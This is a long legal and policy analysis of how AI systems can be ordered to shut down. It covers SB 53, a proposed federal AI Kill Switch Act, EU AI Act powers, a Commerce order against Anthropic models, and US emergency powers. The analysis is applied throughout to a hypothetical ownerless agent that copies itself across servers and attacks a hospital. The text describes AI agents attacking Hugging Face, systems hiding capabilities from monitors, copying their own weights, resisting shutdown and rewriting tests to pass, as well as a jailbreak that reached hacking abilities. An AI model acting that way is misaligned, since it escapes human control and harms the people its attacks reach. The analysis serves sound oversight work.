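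A developer's promise to shut down a model could still become enforceable indirectly. Those larger developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they respond to critical safety incidents, and they can be fined for not following it. A company that promised in its framework to shut down a model in certain circumstances could therefore be fined for leaving it running. But the company decides whether to make that promise, and a fine would not itself stop the model. Cities and counties cannot impose a shutdown duty themselves, because SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how these developers manage catastrophic risk. A bill in Congress would create a federal shutdown duty.

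SB 53 may in one respect apply to an ownerless agent more easily than SB 1047 would have, because its reporting duty covers incidents "pertaining to" a developer's models and isn't expressly limited to copies the developer controls. Suppose Pellwick's agent ran on a model large enough for the Act to cover, and a patient died because the agent had knocked the hospital's booking system offline. The company that trained the model would arguably have to report the death once it discovered the connection. The hospital could report it sooner. Either way, the Office of Emergency Services would know about the agent but would need powers under some other law to stop it.

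## Orders to developers and operators to shut a system down

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would create a federal shutdown duty and let an official order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Congress had not passed it by late November. The European Union already has powers to get a model or system withdrawn, and the US government relied on an export rule for its June order to Anthropic. All of these orders go to companies or people responsible for a system, which limits their use against an agent with no operator.

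### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to an AI system only if developing it took computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company that runs the system would also have to be one that offers it to others, through a hosted service or similar means, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates' revenue. The text published by Lieu's office is dated 13 July, ten days before he introduced the bill, but Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* gives the same thresholds for the introduced version.

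The wording of the revenue test leaves unclear whether it counts revenue from a new model alone or also from the company's earlier models. Suppose a company releases a model in June 2027 and earns $600 million from it by the end of December. If only that model's revenue counts, the law does not apply to the company until January 2028, by which time it may have replaced the model. If revenue from earlier models also counts, the law applies from the first day. The narrower reading would leave out new models, which people know least about.

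The computing test would also shift over time. SB 1047 set a fixed number of operations alongside its cost threshold, whereas this bill's test is based only on what the computing would cost. As prices fell, developers could do more training before the law applied to them. The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct for this when updating both definitions, which the bill would require within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

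Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. A developer that releases its model's weights for free is probably not covered either, since a free download isn't much like a hosted service and brings in little direct revenue. An ownerless agent could well run on such a model.

### What those companies would have to be able to do

The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that protects civilian networks. Its rules would require each company to be able to stop *inference* (running a trained model to produce output), cut off users' access, suspend any account or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considered risky, and shut the system down altogether.

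CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures. A company might slow the model, give it less computing power, switch off a single capability, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. The last measure partly solves a problem that SB 1047 left open, because a power company that uses a model to balance its grid could return to last year's version. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents this graduated response as one of the bill's main features. But CISA could decide not to require these measures, so companies might have fewer options than the press release suggests.

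The bill sets no deadline for completing a shutdown and doesn't require anyone to practise one. CISA could add both requirements by rule, and probably should, given how long OpenAI took to shut down every version of its research model.

### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a *covered incident* had occurred. A system's conduct qualifies if its developer or operator did not intend that conduct and it kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. Interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down also qualifies, as does a system hiding its capabilities, intentions or past actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The remaining category is a *loss-of-control scenario*, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include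 a system that changes its own safety restrictions and one that gets unauthorised access to its own weights.

Most of these incidents can happen before anyone is hurt, so the Secretary wouldn't have to wait for a disaster. The loss-of-control category is so wide that, read literally, it includes a coding assistant that rewrites a test to pass it, and the company would have 15 days to report that to Homeland Security. The requirement that any action be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident should prevent absurd orders.

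In another respect, the definition is too narrow. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack began in a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that agents on the open internet have left that environment. But the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing". An unreleased model also has no outside users or revenue, so OpenAI might not have been a covered company for that model.

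The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order, and no judge would have to approve it. Homeland Security would get no access to the company's servers, as Anadolu explains, so the company's own staff would carry out the shutdown. They would have to do it as soon as practicable, notify operators and users where they could, and confirm the shutdown to the Secretary. CISA would then verify it, by inspection if necessary, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

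The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records of what the system did. Investigators need both, and the saved weights let the company restart the model if the alarm turns out to be false. But someone has to guard the weights in the meantime, which could be difficult if the system has administrator access to the network where they are stored, as OpenAI's agents had in part of OpenAI's research cloud.

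A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order and would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days. The bill does not specify whether that court could suspend the order, though appeals courts normally can. It also sets no end date for the order, unlike the Clean Air Act, which sets one for emergency orders.

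After notice and a hearing, a company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a company that only just met the revenue test, the larger penalty would be nearly fifteen times its daily revenue from the system. For a company earning $20 billion a year from its system, it would be a little over a third of daily revenue, and the company might think that worth paying for a week rather than comply. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, and defying the injunction would be contempt.

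### What a company could do about an escaped copy

A system that has gained access to its own weights can copy itself to machines that its developer doesn't control. The bill counts that access as loss of control, but the Secretary can then issue an order only to "the covered entity at issue", the company that runs the system commercially. The Secretary could not send the order to a cloud company that merely rents out the server where the copy runs, or to the payment service that the copy uses.

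Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, backed the bill partly because advanced models had tried in tests to copy themselves to outside servers. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* also mentioned copying as a way for a model to resist shutdown.

How much the company can do depends on what escaped. If only the agent's program has moved, the company can refuse its requests to the model. If the model's weights have escaped too, shutting down the official service would cut off paying customers and leave the escaped copy running.

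The company could still revoke any passwords and keys that the agent took with it. It could also give cloud companies a digital fingerprint of the weights file to search for, although a simple fingerprint would no longer match if even one number in the file changed. It could describe how the agent behaves and ask whoever hosts the copy to close the account. Many hosts would probably agree, but the bill would not require them to. If the company broke into the host's server to delete the copy, it would normally be committing a crime, because the bill gives it no authority to enter other people's computers.

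It is debatable whether the company would break the law by failing to stop the copy. Unlike SB 1047, the federal bill doesn't limit the duty to models that the developer controls. It would require the ability to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could describe an escaped copy, though a court would more likely decide that the duty covers only the company's own service. A developer might try to satisfy the broader reading by encrypting the weights so that they run only with a key it issues. This would prevent a thief who took the encrypted file from running the model, but it wouldn't stop a system that copied the weights after they were decrypted. If the company were found to have broken the law, the Secretary would have to take good-faith efforts into account when setting a penalty.

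The bill's investigative powers are broader than its emergency powers. The Secretary could subpoena documents and testimony, and the wording doesn't limit subpoenas to covered companies, so officials could make a US cloud company reveal who had rented a machine and what else that customer was renting. They might locate every copy of a system in the country this way but have no power under the bill to make anyone switch them off.

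An order to the developer could achieve little in a case like that of Pellwick's agent. Pellwick was far too small to be a covered company even before it dissolved. If the model's developer was a covered company, the Secretary could perhaps order it to shut down its own hosted version, but each of the agent's three copies already has the weights. A large developer that failed would also stop being covered once it had gone a calendar year without enough revenue, even if a bankruptcy trustee still held the passwords that could stop its systems.

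### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The US government had no such law when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two newly released models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter arrived on 12 June 2026 and applied even to the company's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties.

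The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that officials had heard about a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites reports that another US company had warned officials that researchers could use such a technique to reach the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic objected that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

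Commerce relied on two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department send a company an "is informed" letter, a notice that it needs a licence for particular exports, if there is an unacceptable risk that those exports will serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found the breadth of this one unprecedented.

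It is doubtful whether these provisions allowed the order. A person who uses Fable 5 sends it a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the weights or code. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power.

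Commerce might answer that access gradually gives away the technology, because a rival can question a model repeatedly and train its own on the replies, a practice known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, which an engineer can sometimes do. The export rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and reconstructing a model from its answers is similarly laborious. This seems a good reply, at least for users in the United States. A company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

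The department then relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June it exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the original letter, it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had promised to report security risks and to work with the government on future releases, and Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke those promises (Cyber Security News, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

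The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls need physical chokepoints, which a cloud service lacks. This is a good argument against trying to exclude foreigners, who can hide their location, but it is less convincing about the model as a whole, because Anthropic's control over access was a chokepoint and the model went offline worldwide within hours. However, a copy of Fable 5 on someone else's server would have kept running, since the letter only restricted what Anthropic could supply.

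Lieu's office complains that Commerce had to use an export law "awkwardly" and cites the episode as a reason for the Kill Switch Act. But the Act might not have authorised this order. A jailbreak is something a user does to a model, and none of the bill's covered incidents clearly includes it. Fable 5 was also too new to have had any revenue in the previous year. The bill might therefore have covered neither of the two events its sponsors cite in its favour.

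### The European Union's powers

The European Union's AI Act (2024) puts general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, under different authorities from the AI systems that people build with them.

Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a *systemic risk*, roughly a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves as a possible source of such risk. Officials may hold talks with the provider before making a request, and the Commission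 can make any commitments the provider offers binding. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could use these powers.

Article 93 binds only the provider, the person or company that developed the model, or had it developed, and put it on the European market under its own name. A provider based outside the Union must usually appoint a representative there. This gives officials a contact, but the representative may have no access to the model. A provider can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but Article 93, like SB 1047, offers no way to recall weights that people have downloaded.

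Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product safety rules, must evaluate an AI system if they have sufficient reason to think it threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must require the responsible party to correct, withdraw or recall it by a set deadline of at most 15 working days. If that party does too little, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

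This procedure binds more people than Article 93 does. It applies to all "operators", which the Act defines as the provider, importers, distributors, product manufacturers, representatives and *deployers*, who use an AI system in their work. An authority could therefore order a hospital to stop using a dangerous agent even if the agent's maker had disappeared. A company that only rents out servers would not normally count as an operator.

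An authority might try to use Article 79 against Pellwick's agent by banning European businesses from buying its security reports. If buying a report counts as using the system, which is arguable, the ban would reduce the agent's income, but the copies would keep running until the wallet was empty. The procedure would also be slow for an authority dealing with attacks on a hospital. It can set a deadline shorter than three weeks, but only after it has completed an evaluation and found a breach.

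### Who should decide

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants companies rather than officials to decide when to shut a model down. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch," he said, as quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026).

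On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended mandate would cover search engines and medical software. He proposed a committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a delay. The bill could still advance through regular procedure after Paul's objection, although The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* described it as killed. Paul's concern about scope applies less to Lieu's bill, whose thresholds would exclude nearly all search and medical software.

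Two other bills would give the federal government a role. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) describes a much more drastic proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

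| Bill | Who could require a stop | When | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | Slow, suspend or shut down the system |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Nobody outside the company | When the company chooses | Keep a working kill switch |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Secretary of Commerce | When a company's actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Suspend or restrict development |
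| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Federal government | When a company breaks the ban | Surrender the technology for destruction |

Under both Kennedy's bill and Lieu's, the company builds the switch and its own staff use it. The bills differ only when an official thinks the company should shut the system down and the company doesn't want to.

Companies sometimes misjudge whether to shut a system down, as OpenAI's staff did when they let a test run continue after the alert in June. Officials can misjudge it too, and Kennedy's supporters could point to the unexplained letter about Fable 5. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Lieu's bill partly meets this standard with defined incidents, a report to Congress and court review, although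 the Secretary wouldn't have to show the company any evidence before issuing an order. The bill also leaves companies free to shut down their own models whenever they like. Giving an official the same power makes needless shutdowns more likely and missed ones less likely, which seems a reasonable trade-off if orders stay proportionate and courts can review them quickly.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes giving the government this power for other reasons. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he said that regulation can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", because companies meet the minimum standard and then stop competing to do better. Supporters reply that there is no minimum now. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, notes that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them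 down. Thierer's worry is serious if companies can satisfy CISA with paperwork alone, but regular shutdown drills would address much of it.

Thierer also thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. The Hugging Face attack supports his view. By the time OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, the main attack had been over for a week, and the bill would have given the company another 15 days to report the incident. An order could have sped up the clean-up at OpenAI, but it would have come too late to stop the main attack on Hugging Face.

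Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told Politico that a kill switch is "not enough" and that he wants continuous, automated monitoring of advanced models, FOX 13 Seattle reported. Microsoft's current chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports kill switches under human control. The two proposals work best together, since people use a kill switch only once they know something is wrong. In the 2026 incidents, the operators took much longer to notice the attacks than to end the tests, so earlier detection would have saved more time than a faster switch. Lieu's bill doesn't require companies to monitor their models, and its reporting deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company could reduce what it has to report by monitoring less carefully.

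Jason Rebholz, a security specialist who runs a company that tracks AI agents, raises a more basic objection. He told IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* that a universal switch would be like trying to shut down the internet. None of these bills proposes one, but his comparison applies to copies that have spread beyond their developer's control. Rebholz advises organisations to control their own agents and block outside ones, which is also the main defence left to victims when there is no company that can be ordered to shut the system down.

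The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the post-election session, before new members take their seats on 3 January. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, has also backed a kill switch and hopes for AI legislation in that session, according to MeriTalk. But Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cited sources who saw a different bill, from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. If Lieu's bill doesn't pass in time, he will have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him to their leadership.

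## United States emergency powers over cloud, network and power companies

To stop a copy of an AI system that its developer doesn't control, the US government would have to act through the companies that supply its computing, network connection and electricity. Congress has given the President and several departments emergency powers over these companies, but it designed those powers for wars, foreign threats, shortages and attacks on government networks.

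### Asking a company to end service

A cloud company can cut off a customer under its own terms, so the government may not need to order anything. Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement, for example, lets the company suspend an account as soon as it gives notice if the customer's activity puts others' security at risk, or if the customer is being dissolved. An official could tell the company what the agent was doing.

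Amazon has dropped controversial customers before. It stopped hosting WikiLeaks in December 2010, soon after a senator's staff asked about it. In January 2021 it suspended Parler, a social network where users had posted threats of violence. Parler sued, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore its service.

Officials can ask companies to shut off an AI system, but they can't always threaten companies that refuse. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them. This limit would rarely matter for an agent that breaks into networks, but it could matter for one that publishes political commentary.

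Federal law also lets a cloud company give officials a customer's records without a warrant if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. A separate law protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack, so one cloud company could warn the others. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date of that protection from 30 September to 11 December 2026.

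A voluntary cut-off is probably the fastest way to stop a copy on a large US cloud, but the company might refuse because it doubts the evidence or fears a lawsuit from people who rely on the agent. The agent could also open a new account under another name. In those cases, the government would need the power to give orders.

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The President's main economic power in a peacetime emergency comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. As the Supreme Court explained in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The President can then block, prohibit or compel dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national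 has "any interest".

These orders bind anyone under US jurisdiction, including cloud companies, internet providers and payment services. Wilful disobedience carries up to 20 years in prison. The President can also block property during an investigation, which would help if officials had to act before they knew who was behind an agent.

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) usually applies IEEPA by putting people and organisations on a sanctions list. American companies must then stop dealing with them. In February 2025 OFAC listed Zservers, a Russian company that had rented servers to a ransomware group. The listing cut Zservers off from American business, but it could not by itself switch off a server in Russia.

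In 2020 the Commerce Department tried to use IEEPA more directly against software by prohibiting US companies from hosting TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, or speeding up delivery of its content. Federal judges blocked the prohibitions, mainly because IEEPA doesn't let the President regulate personal communications or the exchange of informational materials such as films and photographs. This is the closest precedent for ordering cloud companies to stop running a program. The government would have a better case against an agent that attacks networks than against one that sends out a newsletter.

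IEEPA would not apply to an ownerless agent with no foreign link, however dangerous the agent was. For example, if an American company built the agent and then dissolved, and the agent runs only on American servers, the threat does not come from abroad and no foreigner has an interest in the account or the files.

Officials would look hard for a foreign interest, and courts have accepted fairly indirect ones. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), an appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of a charity incorporated in Illinois because foreigners benefited from them. The government might argue that a foreign customer has an interest in a report it has paid for, or that a foreign hosting company has an interest in the rent it is owed. But neither interest clearly extends to a separate account with an American cloud company. The government would also have to show that the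 threat came substantially from abroad.

### Whether software that nobody controls is property

The Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) raises another difficulty. OFAC had sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency *mixer*, which pools many people's deposits so that outsiders can't easily trace who withdraws what. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Tornado Cash ran on *smart contracts*, programs that are stored on a blockchain and run when someone calls them.

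Tornado Cash's developers could at first change the contracts that held its pools. In 2020 they gave up that ability in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, and from then on nobody could alter, remove or control those contracts. Six users sued the Treasury, and in November 2024 the court ruled that OFAC had exceeded its authority.

The court reasoned that property must be something that can be owned, and that nobody could own these smart contracts. Nobody could exclude anyone else from using them either, as Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) explains. OFAC's regulations define property to include contracts and services, but the court found that the programs were neither (BakerHostetler, *Victory for Tornado Cash as Court Rules Sanctions Were Unlawful*, 2024). Despite its name, a smart contract is a program and doesn't need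 an agreement between two parties.

This ruling would not protect most AI agents. An agent's files normally sit on machines whose owners can delete them, so the files, the machine and the account can all be property. The ruling covers only smart contracts that nobody can alter, and it binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. It would matter more for an agent that kept its money or essential instructions in such contracts. A developer who gives up control of a smart contract may also put it beyond IEEPA, which would make it harder for the government to stop software that has no operator.

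Even if an agent's wallet counts as property, the government has to show that a foreigner has an interest in it. Cryptocurrency may be ownable and still have no owner the government can identify. Judge Don Willett, who wrote the *Van Loon* opinion, suggested that Congress might update IEEPA for modern technology, but said the court had to apply existing law until then.

### What the tariff ruling changed

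On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources* that IEEPA does not allow the President to impose tariffs. The government had relied on the power to "regulate" imports. The majority read "regulate" alongside the other powers IEEPA lists, which all concern controlling transactions rather than raising money.

This reasoning leaves the power to cut off an agent largely intact, because prohibiting transactions is one of the powers IEEPA lists. According to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, the dissent pointed out that nobody in the case disputed the President's power under IEEPA to ban all imports from a country. If the foreign link is real, an order to stop hosting an agent is a much more ordinary use of the law than a tariff.

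The ruling is less helpful to a President who wants to stretch IEEPA to cover a domestic agent. In a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined, Chief Justice John Roberts applied the *major questions doctrine*, which requires the government to have clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political importance. Roberts wrote that emergency laws are no exception, and he held it against the tariffs that no President had imposed any under IEEPA in about half a century. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reports that he also urged scepticism when a President cites an emergency to take over Congress's powers.

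Lower courts don't have to follow a part of an opinion that only three justices supported, though earlier majorities have also applied the major questions doctrine. The doctrine would probably apply to an order that every US cloud company suspend all AI agents until officials had found the dangerous one, but it is very unlikely to apply to an order to close one account.

### The Defense Production Act

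Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and make companies put government contracts first. The Act doesn't require a foreign threat. "National defence" now includes protecting *critical infrastructure*, the systems on which the country's security, economy or health depends. Dodge (2024) argues in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* that this covers cloud computing and the processors used for AI.

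Dodge wants the government to use the DPA to buy processors, whereas stopping an agent would mean ordering a company not to provide something. The Commerce Department's rules offer some support for such an order, since they allow *directives*, which can require a company to stop producing an item or forbid the use of particular services or facilities. The government gave an order of this general kind in April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency restricted exports of masks and gloves to keep them for American use.

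Masks were in short supply, however, and scarcity is central to Title I. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs without significantly disrupting the civilian market. Officials could perhaps justify those findings for advanced processors in general, but they would struggle to do so for the few machines an agent occupies. A court might conclude that a directive claiming to free those machines for defence work was a pretext.

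The government can't use the Defense Production Act to take over a data centre. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) may be more useful for finding copies of an agent. In 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Act's information-gathering powers to require reports from companies that trained very large AI models or acquired large computing clusters. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the powers remained. Officials could try to use them to learn where an agent was running, if they could connect the request to national defence.

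Most of the Defense Production Act (DPA) is temporary. Those provisions lapsed in October and November 2025, and the Senate text that extended the information-sharing law also moved their expiry date to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the package on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). If the DPA lapses again, agencies won't be able to issue new priority contracts. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* notes that Section 707, which protects companies from liability for obeying DPA orders, would survive. A pending House bill would extend the Act to 2031 but limit the priority power to declared emergencies and disasters.

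### Networks, federal computers and the power grid

Section 706 of the Communications Act contains the most drastic power over networks. If the President proclaims a war or threat of war, the government can close or take control of any wire communication facility. The power over radio also applies in any other proclaimed national emergency. Data centres connect mainly by cable, so the President would usually have to proclaim at least a threat of war to disconnect one.

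Congress wrote the wire provision in 1942 with telephones and telegrams in mind. The definition of wire communication is broad enough to cover an internet provider's cables and probably its routers. It fits a cloud server less well, because running a model is different from carrying messages. Closing a facility would also disconnect everyone else who uses it.

The Department of Homeland Security has a narrower power under section 3553 of title 44 of the US Code. It can issue an emergency directive to a federal agency when a threat substantially endangers that agency's information security. In December 2020, after hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds network-management software, the department used this power to order agencies to disconnect or power down the affected products immediately.

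These directives stop software quickly, but they bind only civilian federal agencies. They can cover a contractor's system if it holds agency information. If an ownerless agent attacked a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, Homeland Security could order the hospital to block it, but it could only advise a private hospital to do so.

One of the Energy Department's two powers over electricity, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, lets it order companies to generate, deliver or transmit power during a shortage or other emergency. The department has used it to keep plants open, including a Michigan coal plant that was about to close in May 2025. The section's wording is about supplying electricity, so it is a poor basis for cutting off a data centre.

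Section 215A of the same Act fits better, but only if the agent threatens the grid. The President must first declare a *grid security emergency*, such as a malicious electronic attack that endangers important parts of the electricity system. The Energy Secretary can then order owners, operators and users of that infrastructure to take protective measures for up to 15 days, and can renew the order. A big data centre might count as a user, and disconnecting it might protect the grid. The data centre's owner could question whether an attack is "malicious" if no person intended it.

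| Power | Trigger | Who must obey | Can it stop a service? | Past use to stop a service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Anyone under US jurisdiction | Yes, if a foreigner has an interest in the property | Sanctions on foreign hosts; judges blocked the TikTok prohibitions |
| DPA, Title I | A defence need and a finding of scarcity | US companies | Possibly, by directive | Limits on exports of masks, but no known order to stop a cloud service |
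| Section 706, wire | Proclaimed war or threat of war | Owners of wire facilities | Yes, by closing the facility | None since the Second World War |
| Homeland Security directives | Substantial threat to a federal agency | Civilian federal agencies | Yes, on agency systems | SolarWinds, 2020 |
| Section 202(c) | Power shortage or similar emergency | Power companies | Doubtful | Used to keep plants running |
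| Section 215A | Declared grid security emergency | Owners, operators and users of critical grid equipment | Yes, if that protects the grid | No publicly known order |

### Constitutional limits

If none of these laws applied, the President might claim the power to act anyway. President Harry Truman tried this in 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that he could not. Some laws allowed the President to seize property, including through the DPA's requisition power, but Truman had not met their conditions.

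Courts usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. The President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. When Congress has been silent, the President's power may depend on how urgent the situation is.

A President who ordered cloud companies to shut down an agent would argue that Congress had been silent about agents, which would put the order in *Youngstown*'s middle category. The companies would reply that Congress had already legislated on closing networks and had reserved the power over cables for war. Congress's failure to pass the AI Kill Switch Act would be weaker evidence against the President, since Congress often fails to pass bills it doesn't oppose. Courts might well accept an order lasting a few hours during an attack, but a President who relied on the middle category for weeks would have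 a weak case.

Even with a valid statute, the government must respect due process. An ownerless agent has no right to a hearing, but the cloud company and the agent's customers may have property at stake. In an emergency the government can usually act first and hear objections soon afterwards, but it still has to give reasons. In 2012 an appeals court found that OFAC had given Al Haramain, an Oregon charity it had sanctioned under IEEPA, too little notice of the case against it. The court also held that OFAC should have obtained a warrant before freezing a domestic organisation's assets.

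The government must pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, but it may not have to pay for ordering a business to stop. During the Second World War, it took over a coal company's mine and had to compensate the company. It also ordered gold mines to close, but did not have to compensate their owners because it never took possession of the mines (*United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.*, 1958). By analogy, the government would probably owe nothing for a temporary order to switch off an agent, but could owe substantial compensation if it took over the data centre and ran it.

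Free speech objections are strongest when an order affects other people's communications. In 2004 a federal court struck down a Pennsylvania law that made internet providers block child pornography, partly because the providers had also blocked more than a million lawful websites that shared internet addresses with the targets. The government would avoid this problem by ordering a company to close one account rather than disconnect a whole data centre. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred companies from hosting TikTok while it remained under Chinese control. Congress had written that law for such apps, so the government no longer needed to rely on IEEPA.

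### Pellwick's agent

The copy on the US cloud is easy to stop if the cloud company agrees. Pellwick has dissolved and its agent is attacking other people's networks, and either fact would justify suspending the account under terms like Amazon's. The cloud company should suspend the account before deleting anything, because the files may contain the wallet's key and show where the other copies run.

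If the company refused, the government would have few legal means to compel it. The government could argue under IEEPA that much of the threat comes from the copy abroad, and that the foreign host has an interest in the shared wallet because the host is paid from it. This might justify blocking the wallet, but it is a weaker basis for closing the American account, which belongs to a defunct American company and in which the host has no obvious interest. The DPA requires scarcity, section 706 requires at least a threat of war, and powers over the electric grid would not cover a hospital's booking system.

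IEEPA is more useful against the foreign host. A 2015 presidential order lets the Treasury sanction people abroad who support serious cyberattacks on the United States, and a host that kept serving the agent after repeated warnings might qualify. American companies would then have to stop dealing with the host. A host that valued that business might close the agent's account to get off the list, but sanctions would have no effect on a host with no American business.

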